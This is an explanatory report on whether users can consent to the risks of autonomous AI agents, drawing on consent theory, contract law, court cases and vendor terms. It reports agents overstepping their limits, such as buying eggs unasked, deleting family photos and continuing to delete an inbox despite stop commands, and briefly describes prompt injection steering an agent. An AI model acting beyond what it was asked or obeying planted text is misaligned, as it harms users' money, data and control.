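# Whether users can meaningfully consent to the risks of autonomous AI agents

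## What AI agents do and what consent requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. It sends the message, deletes the file or buys the ticket itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot leaves the user to act on what it writes. The user may see each step as it happens, see it afterwards, or never see it. Before the agent starts, she has accepted the vendor's terms, usually by clicking a button, and connected her accounts. The terms typically make her responsible for what the agent does. People disagree about whether clicking to accept these terms is meaningful consent, because nobody, including the vendor, can list in advance everything the agent might do.

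Ordinary consumers now face the question of consent. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide in December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots can now sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Travel is one of their advertised uses (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*), and Booking.com has its own AI travel agent, Lola (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

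Suppose a traveller wants to go to her cousin's wedding in Lisbon and asks an agent to book flights and a hotel for under $1,200. She gives it her card and access to her inbox, which has the invitation, and her browser, which is logged in to an airline's site. Vendors now sell agents that do something close to this.

### The loop and the user's controls

An agent works in a loop. Its AI model reads the goal, chooses an action, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it judges the task complete. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* describes the company's coding agent chaining dozens of actions, each depending on what the last one turned up. The traveller's agent might first search her inbox for the invitation. It finds the date, 12 June, so it searches for flights on the 10th. The cheapest fare sells out at checkout, so the agent tries another airline, which requires a passport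 number before quoting a price.

The traveller agreed to a sequence of acts that nobody had yet planned, and this causes most of the difficulty about consent.

What an agent can reach and how often it must come back to the user both limit what can happen inside the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats these limits separately. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, a design choice separate from how capable the agent is. An agent that runs all day unsupervised is therefore highly autonomous even if it can use only a calculator, while one with many tools has little autonomy if it constantly stops for feedback. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the user's role.

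| User's role | How the work divides | The Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | She searches for flights and has the agent compare two fares |
| Collaborator | Both plan and both do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any moment | She picks the flight while the agent looks for hotels |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for preferences and feedback | The agent asks how far from the venue she is willing to stay |
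| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step | She confirms the payments and little else |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has an activity log and an off-switch | She finds the tickets in her inbox |

These levels appear to users as on-screen controls. An autonomy setting determines which actions an agent may take without asking. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In its automatic mode, a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, and the user sees far fewer questions. A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse a single action. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for agents, requires a permission prompt for every purchase, in which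 the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. A standing rule covers a whole kind of action in advance. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) describes two examples, spending caps and merchant restrictions.

Vendors do not expect approval prompts to last. In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, imagines a user who has approved a thousand purchases and whose agent then asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged user may rubber-stamp such requests. They also point out that an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not recognise which actions are consequential.

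### How agents go wrong

Five kinds of failure matter most for consent, and all of them could happen with the Lisbon trip. In a plain error, the agent interprets an instruction correctly but carries it out wrongly, such as by booking July instead of June. In a misread instruction, the agent follows a meaning the user did not intend. Told to get her there by Saturday, it might book a flight that lands on Saturday night, after the ceremony. Overreach is doing more than the user asked, such as accepting the invitation on her behalf and adding a guest. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction. A hidden line on a hotel's page could lead it to forward her messages to a stranger. Oversharing is disclosing more personal data than the task needs, or disclosing it to more parties than the task needs.

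An agent can overshare even when nothing else goes wrong. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report of a three-day workshop of thirty experts, describes an agent that sends a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to the next. The first restaurant still has the address. The report argues that current consent mechanisms don't suit tasks full of retries and fallbacks, because they treat permission as a single event with a single purpose.

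The broadest record of such failures so far is *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of breakdown between agents and people. The most common kind, with 261 incidents, involved an agent whose reach or actions exceeded what the user understood they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. These figures cover only incidents that reached the press and the databases, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a given user is to experience a failure.

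These findings undermine the idea that a cautious setting removes any kind of risk. All twelve kinds of breakdown occurred both where users took part in every step and where agents ran on their own. More autonomy changed what a person could still do about the failure. Someone who had asked an agent to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some fifteen years of family photographs had gone. Another agent kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop. The egg purchase shows that a product's assigned level of autonomy can be a poor guide to how it behaves. Feng and colleagues class Operator as a collaborator, the second-lowest level, but Wang and colleagues file the purchase under high autonomy because they coded the role the user actually had at the moment of failure. The user had agreed to work with a collaborator and got an agent that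 acted with high autonomy.

In that case, the agent could use the journalist's card to buy things, but he had asked it only to search. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concludes that permission systems should keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. Consent also requires keeping the two separate.

### The conditions of informed consent

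The fullest account of what consent requires comes from medicine. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter in Faden and Beauchamp's (1986) book on the history and theory of informed consent, begins with the five elements that most writers accept: someone discloses the relevant information, and the person understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents.

Faden and Beauchamp then argue that disclosure, one of the items on the list, is not necessary, since a surgeon who needs an operation can give informed consent to it without being told anything. (An engineer who builds agents could likewise skip the warnings.) They also find "consents" too weak a word for the last step, because a person can go along with something without giving permission for it, as a child does when submitting to a punishment at school and as many patients do with their doctors.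 To authorise is to use one's own authority to give another the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what follows. In what they call its first sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation, which means that a person with substantial understanding, substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises someone to do a particular thing. She must also understand that she is authorising it.

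Requiring only substantial understanding keeps the standard achievable. In their encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) warn that nobody could ever give consent if it required full disclosure and complete understanding, and that the term would lose its moral significance if a signature were enough. The person needs to understand the material risks, which are those a reasonable person would need to understand in order to choose among the alternatives.

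The second sense of informed consent is institutional, meaning that consent is effective if it satisfies whatever rules are in force. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid as long as a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. A person can also fully authorise a procedure without giving legally valid consent. In one of their examples, a well-informed nineteen-year-old authorises the donation of her kidney to her injured twin, but her consent is legally void because the state's age of consent to surgery is twenty-one.

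Clicking "I agree" appears to be the institutional kind of consent. Institutions need rules that they can apply to millions of people, and Faden and Beauchamp accept that such rules may depart from the ideal for reasons of cost and fairness, though they put the burden of proof on whoever defends the departure. They see no rational way to set the percentage of real authorisations that a good rule must produce, so they compare sets of rules instead. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer people who have truly authorised, and lets through fewer who have not. Designers of permission screens could use this test unchanged.

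Philosophers have criticised the account in two ways. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* rejects the clean split between the senses. If legally valid consent presupposes real autonomy, then a court that upholds a form the signer never understood relies on a legal fiction, something it treats as true whether or not it is. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the emphasis on autonomous authorisation, chiefly for clinical research, and focuses on whether the transaction between the parties is fair. On the first view, the traveller's click is harder to defend as consent to an agent's risks, because she lacks the understanding it is supposed to represent. On the second, fair terms could perhaps make up for that lack.

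A medical standard may not apply to AI agents. Faden and Beauchamp grant that "informed consent" could be extended to cover appliance repairs or "hiring an agent", but they deny that the term has ever meant this in the literature, and they confine it to medicine and research. The case for extending it is that the traveller resembles a patient in the respects that matter. She gives access to something valuable to a party whose workings she cannot inspect, and she relies on others to tell her what may go wrong. But the agent she authorises is not a professional and owes her no duties. A surgeon who accepts an authorisation also accepts responsibility for proceeding with care. Software cannot accept that share of the responsibility, so it has to fall on the vendor, the user or nobody.

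### Three jobs for one "yes"

Arguments about consent to AI agents often go wrong because a user's consent may have to serve three different purposes. It may make exposing her to a risk morally acceptable, authorise the agent's acts so that an airline can treat a booking as hers, or determine who pays when money goes missing. Bioethicists draw related distinctions among the functions of consent, although a contributor replies in Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* that authorisation remains the core of the concept.

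A user's "yes" can serve one purpose of consent without serving the others. Suppose the traveller is a security researcher who understands prompt injection and decides that the convenience is worth the risk. A planted instruction then leads the agent to buy gift cards for a thief. She knowingly accepted the risk, so the vendor may not have wronged her by exposing her to it, but she never authorised the purchase, just as a patient who accepts a risk of infection does not authorise the infection. Or suppose that she knows nothing of such attacks and has clicked through terms that leave all losses with her. If a court enforces those terms, her "yes" settles who pays, but it neither authorises the purchase nor justifies the vendor in exposing her to the risk.

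Payment rules already separate authorising a purchase from accepting the loss if it goes wrong. A user's fingerprint authorises a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that existing card protections for eligible disputes remain, so her approval does not by itself leave her with the loss. According to Forestell, Visa usually judges a disputed charge by whether the customer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. With an agent, both answers can be yes and the result still wrong, because "something happened in the middle", as Forestell put it. Visa is changing its systems to prevent such cases, but that does not settle who should pay when one occurs. Faden and Beauchamp's account suggests part of an answer: the person who authorises an act may bear full responsibility for the outcome, but only on the assumption that the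 other party acted responsibly and without negligence. If an agent makes a booking for the wrong month, it is not clear that this condition is met.

The traveller's consent does not cover everyone the agent may affect. Her inbox contains her cousin's address and other guests' messages. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent governs the effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent, and the traveller can hardly consent on their behalf.

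There are four competing views about what a user's own consent can do. Some hold that a competent adult who clicks to accept the terms has agreed to them, whether or not she read them, and is responsible for the consequences. Others hold that she consents only if the vendor has told her the material risks in a form she can understand. A third group thinks she can validly consent even to harms that nobody can yet describe, provided that institutions set limits on the agent and monitor its use. A fourth group holds that certain protections should apply no matter what she agreed to.

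## The view that clicking "I agree" is enough

American contract law holds people to what they sign whether or not they have read it. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although the only penalty for skipping the terms is being unable to plead ignorance of them later. The US Supreme Court was already treating the rule as settled in Upton v. Tribilcock (1875). The rule rests on the objective theory of contract, which holds that people agree to whatever their words and acts would reasonably convey to the other side. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that he would hold a party to the usual meaning of his words even if twenty bishops proved that he had meant something else. On this view, the traveller who clicks "I agree" has agreed, because her click reasonably conveys agreement to the vendor, who can't know what she is thinking.

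In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), the contract theorist Randy Barnett answers the objection that people cannot consent to a clause they have not read. He imagines a man who asks a friend to write down whatever she wants him to do and seal it in an envelope, and who promises to do it. The man has made a real promise, and he knows what kind of promise it is, although he does not know what is in the envelope. The traveller likewise knows that she is accepting terms she has not read. Barnett accepts that such a promise does not cover terms so strange that no reasonable person would expect them.

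Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, had drawn a similar limit in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He conceded that nobody assents to the clauses of a standard form one by one. The customer assents specifically to the few terms the parties bargained over and to the broad type of transaction. She gives a "blanket assent" to any other terms that are "not unreasonable or indecent" and that leave the bargained terms with their reasonable meaning. For the traveller, the bargain is a monthly fee for an assistant that does what she asks. The hardest question for this view is whether that bargain includes a clause about things she did not ask for.

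The economic case is better known, and much of it comes from ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone directories into a database, which it sold to consumers at a low price and to businesses at a higher one. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online, in breach of a licence that came inside the box and appeared on screen when the program ran. Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced the licence because Zeidenberg could have read it and returned the product. He added that if ProCD could not enforce the restriction on consumers, it would have to charge everyone the same price, and households would pay more. A similar argument applies to agents. A vendor that had to cover every loss would charge more for subscriptions, so people who use an agent to compare hotels would help cover the losses of people who give one control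 of a company's payroll.

Harsh terms may also be milder in practice than they look. Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner argue in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* (2006) that a seller with a reputation to protect will often treat honest customers better than the contract requires, and enforce the one-sided terms only against customers who try to take advantage of the seller. A vendor might give the traveller a refund for the mistaken hotel booking but refuse one to a user who approved a purchase and then blamed the agent.

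Two further arguments apply specifically to agents. The first is that the user picks the task, connects the accounts, sets the budget and keeps the benefit when things go well, while the vendor doesn't know whether her inbox holds a wedding invitation or a client's trade secrets. The second is that merchants need to know that a booking will stand. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the electronic transactions law that 49 US states have adopted probably lets an AI agent bind its user to a purchase without human review. These arguments are persuasive for risks the user controls, such as how much money the agent can reach, but much weaker for a fault in the model, which only the vendor can find and fix.

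### How courts test online assent

A company cannot invoke the duty to read until it has shown that the customer had reason to know there were terms to read. Courts therefore examine the screen closely and classify online agreements by its design.

| Design | What the user does | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Clickwrap | Ticks a box or clicks a button to say that she agrees to the terms | Binding |
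| Sign-in wrap | Clicks "Sign up" or "Continue" near a notice that doing so means agreeing | Depends on the screen |
| Browsewrap | Uses a site that has a link to its terms somewhere on the page | Not binding unless she knew of the terms |

If the company can't prove that the user actually knew of the terms, the court first asks whether the screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice that terms existed, and then whether the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement to them.

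In Specht v. Netscape (2002), the company failed at the first step, which is to give users notice of the terms. Users had clicked a button to download a free Netscape program, and they later alleged that it sent the company information about their downloads. The only mention of a licence was below the button, where they would have had to scroll down to see it. The federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce the licence's arbitration clause because clicking "Download" does not signal assent to terms that a reasonably careful person would not have known about.

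The same court ruled for the company in Meyer v. Uber (2017). Spencer Meyer had registered for Uber on his phone. Directly below the registration button, Uber notified him that creating an account meant agreeing to its terms of service, and provided a blue underlined link to them. The screen was uncluttered, and he could see all of it without scrolling. The court held that this notice was enough to bind him to the terms, whether or not he followed the link.

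In Berman v. Freedom Financial Network (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states stated the two questions as given above and found that two websites failed both. The notice was in tiny grey type, overshadowed by a large green "continue" button, and the links were underlined but otherwise looked like the text around them. The sites did not tell visitors that pressing "continue" would count as agreement. In Chabolla v. ClassPass (2025), a divided panel of the same court applied the test to a woman who had signed up for a trial of fitness classes over several screens. One notice said that she agreed by "signing up", but the button beside it read "Continue", and a later button read "Redeem now". The majority found that she had not unambiguously agreed. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, warning that small differences in layout would now decide cases and that websites would switch to clickwrap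 for safety.

A plain "I agree" box nearly always satisfies this test, so a vendor can meet it with little design work. The test concerns the existence of the terms, not whether the user knew what they said, so a clause about agents is as binding on page forty as on page one.

### What the terms assign to users

The terms users accept when they click are mostly one-sided. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) coded the terms of 86 AI tools, collected between January and May 2025. Of these, 84.9% purported to bar negligence claims, 97.7% excluded or limited warranties, and 83.7% fixed or capped damages. Where the limit was a fixed sum, it ranged from $50 to $500. The provider could change the terms unilaterally in 88.4% of the tools, and more than half of all 86 allowed changes without meaningful notice.

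Some of Newman and Sawicki's findings favour the vendors. Only 54.7% of the terms had an arbitration clause, against 66% in an earlier study of online terms across other industries, and most of those clauses left small-claims court open. But one company had chosen the courts of "Netherlands County", California, which does not exist. Newman and Sawicki suspect that an AI tool wrote that clause, and it seems that nobody at the company had read it, although users have a duty to read the terms.

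The largest vendors' terms now include clauses about what agents do, which Newman and Sawicki did not count. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions that dots and other agentic features take "on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits, supervise in proportion to the stakes, watch their accounts and report payment errors to their bank. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that actions may contain errors or fail to operate as the user intended.

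Both companies also limit what she can recover. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap its liability at $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Suppose the traveller has paid $20 a month for a year and the agent wastes her whole $1,200 budget. Even if she proved the vendor was at fault, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, unless a court set the cap aside.

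SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover use of the chatbot Grok outside the social network X, are the broadest of the group. They list sending messages, modifying files and dealing with financial institutions among Grok's possible "Agentic Actions", and make the user responsible for "any consequences, costs, or liabilities" that follow. The company disclaims all liability for these actions as far as the law allows.

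People who use Grok on X come under X's own terms, which changed on 9 October 2026. *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) states that users are responsible for their use of X's services, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". Outside the UK, the European Union and four neighbouring countries, disputes go to Texas courts under Texas law, or to arbitration if those courts are unavailable. Where the law permits, users give up jury trials and class actions. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-generated summary of the new terms, also lists a liability cap of $100 or the amount paid, and a one-year limit for bringing federal claims.

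Google warns consumers more directly. Its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes the feature as experimental and says users are responsible for Gemini's actions. For a business product, Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for everything the agents do. A help page is easier to read than a contract, but it binds a user only if the terms she accepted incorporate it. Google (2026) opens those general terms by acknowledging, "We know it's tempting to skip these Terms of Service".

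A new customer who clicks through a clear sign-up screen is probably bound by clauses like these, at least as far as contract formation goes. OpenAI's agent clause is in a second document, which the main terms incorporate by link. Courts generally accept incorporation by link if the reference is clear.

Existing customers are a harder case, because someone who joined ChatGPT in 2023 clicked "I agree" years before dots existed. OpenAI promises thirty days' notice of changes that materially harm users and applies other changes as soon as it posts them. A new agent clause could arguably be either kind. X treats anyone who kept using the service after 9 October as having agreed to its new terms, and told users that they "may" see a notification. In Douglas v. Talk America (2007), a federal appeals court refused to bind a telephone customer to new terms that the company had posted on its website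 without telling him. An X user who saw no notice could make the same argument, but it would be much weaker coming from someone who saw the notice and kept using the service.

### Unconscionability and the act nobody asked for

Once a contract exists, the main general defence against a harsh clause is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a term that is too unfair. California's version matters most here because California law governs OpenAI's terms and was the most common choice of law in Newman and Sawicki's sample. It has two parts. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties reached the agreement, specifically whether one side had no real power to negotiate and whether the term came as a surprise. Substantive unconscionability concerns whether the term itself is unreasonably one-sided. A court must find some of each, but a lot of one can make up for having only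 a little of the other.

Suppose the traveller's agent books her flights correctly but then spends $900 on a non-refundable tour of the Algarve, though she never mentioned a tour. The seller did nothing wrong and won't refund her, so she asks the agent's vendor for the $900. The vendor points to the clause that makes her responsible for the agent's actions.

The judge would first work out what the clause means, and might not need to go further. Courts read unclear standard terms against the company that drafted them, and several of these clauses are unclear about whether they cover actions the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's covers actions taken "on your behalf". The traveller would say that a tour she never wanted was not on her behalf, and the vendor would say that the phrase means "using your account". SpaceXSI makes the user responsible for "Agentic Actions" in one sentence and for "any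 Agentic Actions you direct" in another, and she did not direct this one. Anthropic defines "Actions" as those the service takes "based on your Inputs", which could cover anything that resulted from her request. Agency law partly determines how far a request authorises what the agent does next.

If the clause does cover the tour, she can fairly easily show a modest degree of procedural unconscionability. She could not negotiate, and shopping around would not have helped much because the main competitors have similar clauses, which is usually enough. Surprise is harder to show. OpenAI's clause is short, in plain English and under its own heading, and Anthropic prints its liability limits in capitals and says it does so to make sure readers see them. But the clause she needed to see was in a linked document, and the words "actions they take" would not bring a $900 tour to mind.

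The substantive part would decide the case. A court judges the clause as of the day she agreed to it, so she cannot win just by showing that it worked out badly. But this also helps her, because the court would look at how much the clause could cover, and it covers every act of a system that even the vendor cannot fully predict. She would add that the vendor trained and tested the agent, can repair it, and can spread losses over all its customers, while she could do none of this. The vendor would reply that she set no spending limit, that she could have required approval for each purchase, that software companies have capped their liability for decades, and that a $20-a-month service cannot come with unlimited insurance. Precedent mostly favors the vendor. Newman and Sawicki report that US courts generally, and increasingly, enforce terms that bar negligence claims, and call unconscionability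 "a high hurdle to clear".

Much would depend on what the vendor used the clause to do. The mildest use is to make the traveller answer to the seller for the booking. Barring her from recovering losses caused by the vendor's own negligence is harsher, and an indemnity, which requires her to repay the vendor when someone else sues it, is harsher still. If a planted instruction led the agent to send the wedding guests' addresses to a stranger, and a guest sued Anthropic, the indemnity in Anthropic's consumer terms could on its face make the traveller pay. SpaceXSI's consumer terms have a similar indemnity, but OpenAI asks for one only from businesses. A court could enforce the clause in part, holding her to purchases within the task but refusing to apply it to the tour or the leak.

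Llewellyn's test supports the same distinction. A reasonable customer might accept a clause that leaves her to bear ordinary mistakes on the Lisbon booking in exchange for a cheaper service. A clause that makes her pay for anything the agent does without being asked arguably defeats the bargain she made, which was for an assistant that does what she asks. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, has a related rule that excludes a standard term if the drafter had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal had she known about the term. Few courts have used this rule outside insurance cases.

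No court appears to have ruled on such a clause as of early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum reports only a suggestion that disclaimers placing all responsibility on users may be unconscionable. It also notes that companies cannot contract out of a statutory rule that lets people cancel some automated purchases if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Newman and Sawicki say it is unclear whether the broadest disclaimers in their sample are enforceable.

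The terms make an early ruling unlikely. A loss of $900 rarely justifies a lawsuit, class-action waivers stop users from pooling their claims, and many of the remaining cases will go to a private arbitrator. Having to sue far from home may also deter users. When X first steered lawsuits to a particular Texas district in 2024, the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick said it might be unconscionable to make a poor person with a small claim travel there, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk's X changes its terms of service to steer user lawsuits*. Under X's new terms, a user who won that argument would end up in arbitration.

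### Radin, Kim and the replies

Margaret Jane Radin, a well-known critic of standard terms, sees a problem with them even before the question of unconscionability arises. In *Boilerplate* (2013), she argues that lawyers have gradually weakened the idea of agreement from actual consent to a sign of consent, and then to a chance to find out that terms existed. She doesn't think this last stage is consent at all. She also objects on democratic grounds that when millions of people accept the same form, a company in effect replaces the rights legislatures gave them with its own rules. Agent clauses fit her description well, since vendors are deciding who pays for an agent's mistakes before any court or legislature has done so.

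Defenders of the contract view can answer the first charge by using Barnett's envelope to argue that the traveller knows she is accepting unread terms, and that treating her as incapable of that choice shows her little respect. They can answer the second by pointing out that legislatures can still void any clause they dislike and courts can strike out unreasonable ones. The first answer is a good one for ordinary clauses. The second makes blanket assent safe only if courts see the clauses, and terms that send disputes to arbitration and limit recovery to $100 make that less likely.

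Nancy Kim makes a more practical criticism in *Wrap Contracts* (2013), which is that digital terms cost nothing to lengthen and a click feels less like a commitment than a signature. She would let a general click cover terms that protect a company's legitimate interests, but require a separate act of assent for each term that takes away a user's rights. For agents, this might mean a box beside the sentence "I will pay for purchases I did not ask for". Critics usually reply that people would tick that box as thoughtlessly as the others and would resent the extra work. Kim counts the nuisance as an advantage, because a company that had to show every new customer such a sentence might drop the term.

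The reply also weakens the contract view. If a tick beside one plain sentence would be poor evidence of what the traveller accepts, a single click on the whole agreement can't be better evidence. A defender can admit this and still hold her to the contract because the rules are predictable and the price is low. But that argument is about whether the terms are a fair deal, and it would work equally well if she had never been asked to click.

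## The view that users must be told the material risks

A vendor tests an agent before releasing it and learns many of the ways the agent fails. The customer sees none of this, although she is the one who could lose money or files. People who hold the second view think her consent is invalid because she lacks this information. If the traveller had known that agents sometimes delete things without being asked, she might have backed up her files first or kept the agent out of her inbox. Because only the vendor knew, it in effect made that choice for her. Doctors routinely made such choices for patients until judges required them to disclose the risks that bear on a patient's decision.

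The law professor Amy Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also compares people who use AI to patients. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, extend medical consent to AI agents that diagnose disease. They describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may read a patient's chest X-ray without a radiologist checking the result. Nobody tells the patients that software made the decision or how often it is wrong.

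Brown and Yamoah argue that although engineers often can't explain how a model reached its answer, a clinic can always tell patients that a model was involved and what its limits are. Likewise, a vendor that can't explain why its agent deleted a folder can still warn users that the agent sometimes deletes folders.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on the question of duty. Sellers owe their customers less than doctors owe their patients, so unlike doctors, they need not disclose reasonable alternatives. Stein accepts that forcing a company to tell customers about its competitors' products would make little sense. With agents, though, the most useful alternatives are often the vendor's own settings, and telling the traveller that she can require approval for every purchase does not send her to a competitor.

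### Four tests of a material risk

Nobody can disclose every risk, so this view needs a test for which risks are material. The most lenient test is professional custom, which requires a doctor to disclose whatever other doctors in the field would disclose. If courts applied this test to agents, the industry would set its own standard. A vendor could pass by telling customers only that agents make mistakes, as long as other vendors disclosed no more than that.

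In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected professional custom as the standard for what doctors must tell patients. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with back pain, had a spinal operation that carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, which his surgeon had not mentioned. He fell from his hospital bed the next day and ended up partly paralysed. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding whether to have the treatment. Severity counts as well as likelihood, so a doctor may have to mention even a very small chance of death, but need not mention dangers that everyone knows about.

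The UK Supreme Court went further in Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, partly because she believed most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The court adopted the reasonable-person test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The obstetrician's reason for keeping quiet was good evidence that the risk was material, since she expected the information to change people's decisions. If a vendor left a risk off its sign-up screen for fear that people would turn the feature off, that would likewise be good evidence that the risk was material.

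The particular-patient test is awkward to apply to agents. An agent with access to a user's inbox could work out in seconds that she is a divorce lawyer whose clients' letters must stay private, but she would already have given it the access she needed to be warned about. Few people would want a vendor to go through their mail to decide which risks to disclose. It would be simpler for the vendor to ask her beforehand what she plans to use the agent for.

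American consumer law supplies a fourth test. The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* defines information as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's conduct or decision with regard to a product. This test fits agents better than the medical ones do because it covers conduct. A patient must accept or refuse a spinal operation as a whole, so American courts usually require the injured patient to show that a reasonable person would have refused it. But a user can accept an agent and change its settings. Learning about accidental purchases might not put the traveller off using one, but it might well lead her to set a $1,200 spending cap.

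The FTC's deception rule mostly covers misleading claims and half-truths, so a seller that says nothing may escape it. In International Harvester (1984), the manufacturer had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could erupt from its tractors when they opened the tank. Some 1.3 million tractors were involved, and about a dozen people had been burned, one fatally. The Commission found the silence unfair because the injuries were serious and farmers could not avoid a danger they had never heard of. It did not treat the silence as deceptive, because sellers leave out countless facts that some buyer would want to know.

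Agent vendors can more easily be accused of telling half-truths. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it said the agent should ask for approval before significant actions such as submitting an order, but Operator bought eggs for a journalist without asking. A vendor that repeats such an assurance after learning that its agent sometimes fails to ask is omitting a material fact.

### Assumption of risk and early users

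A company that has injured a customer sometimes argues that she knowingly accepted the risk. Lawyers call this defence assumption of risk, and if it fully succeeds, she recovers nothing. Stein finds that some form of it survives in 48 of the 50 US states, although many now treat part of it as a reason to reduce damages rather than deny them.

The company must show that the customer took the risk voluntarily and knowingly. She must have known the facts that created the danger and appreciated the danger itself, and in most states the test is what she herself understood. General awareness is not enough. In one case that Stein cites, the court held that an experienced mechanic's knowledge that welding was risky did not establish that he had assumed the risk of a flame set off by drilling. Early electricity cases followed the same pattern. In 1909 a Montana court held that a carpenter killed by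 a shock had not assumed the risk, because he was not an electrician. In 1919 a North Carolina court held that a man with over a decade's experience of electric wires had assumed it.

By this reasoning, a line in the terms warning that "actions may contain errors" doesn't tell the traveller enough. She would gather that a booking might go wrong but learn nothing about prompt injection.

Stein sees a dilemma for courts because early users of AI volunteer eagerly but know little about the risks. If courts read the defence broadly, companies could portray almost every early adopter as having knowingly accepted the risk, and injured users would rarely recover damages. If courts read it narrowly, hardly any company could use it, because hardly anyone fully appreciates the risks of a system whose own developers can't foresee all its failures. She gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed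 because it failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

Her solution borrows two ideas from medicine. Companies would have to disclose more, and courts would judge non-expert users by what a reasonable person would have known and experts by what they actually knew. The reasonable-person standard would stop people from gaining an advantage by staying ignorant. It seems fair as long as reasonable people have had a chance to learn about the risks, which for now depends heavily on what vendors tell them. As agents became familiar, the standard would increasingly favour vendors, much as American courts came to expect railway passengers to look after themselves.

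Calling a feature experimental, as Google does with auto browse, does not tell users what it could do to their files, though vendors may hope the label is enough. Courts do sometimes hold patients to their choice of an unconventional treatment. Stein cites people who chose such treatments for cancer over the surgery their doctors advised, but those patients had heard the medical advice and rejected it.

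Disclosure can also disadvantage users, since a user who goes ahead after a vendor has clearly described a danger may have legally accepted the risk. But in 2002 a Rhode Island court held that a consent form patients had signed, which covered accidents to their frozen embryos, did not release the hospital from a claim that it had carelessly destroyed them. Similarly, a warning that agents sometimes delete files would not excuse a vendor that had ignored a known bug.

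Most of Stein's cases involve bodily injury, whereas consumer agents mainly lose people's money or data. American tort law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses, so the contract will usually determine who pays for the Algarve tour. The cases are more useful as a guide to what it means to accept a risk knowingly.

### Which agent risks are material

Some agent failures are clearly immaterial. The traveller's agent might miss a slightly cheaper fare, but the loss would be small and everyone expects it. The six risks below are more serious.

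| Risk | Severity for the user | What vendors know | What she might do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible deletion | Potentially grave, since no refund replaces family photographs | They test for destructive actions | Back up her files or withhold permission to delete |
| Unwanted purchase | Usually limited by her card and sometimes refundable | Their terms anticipate payment errors | Set a cap or require approval |
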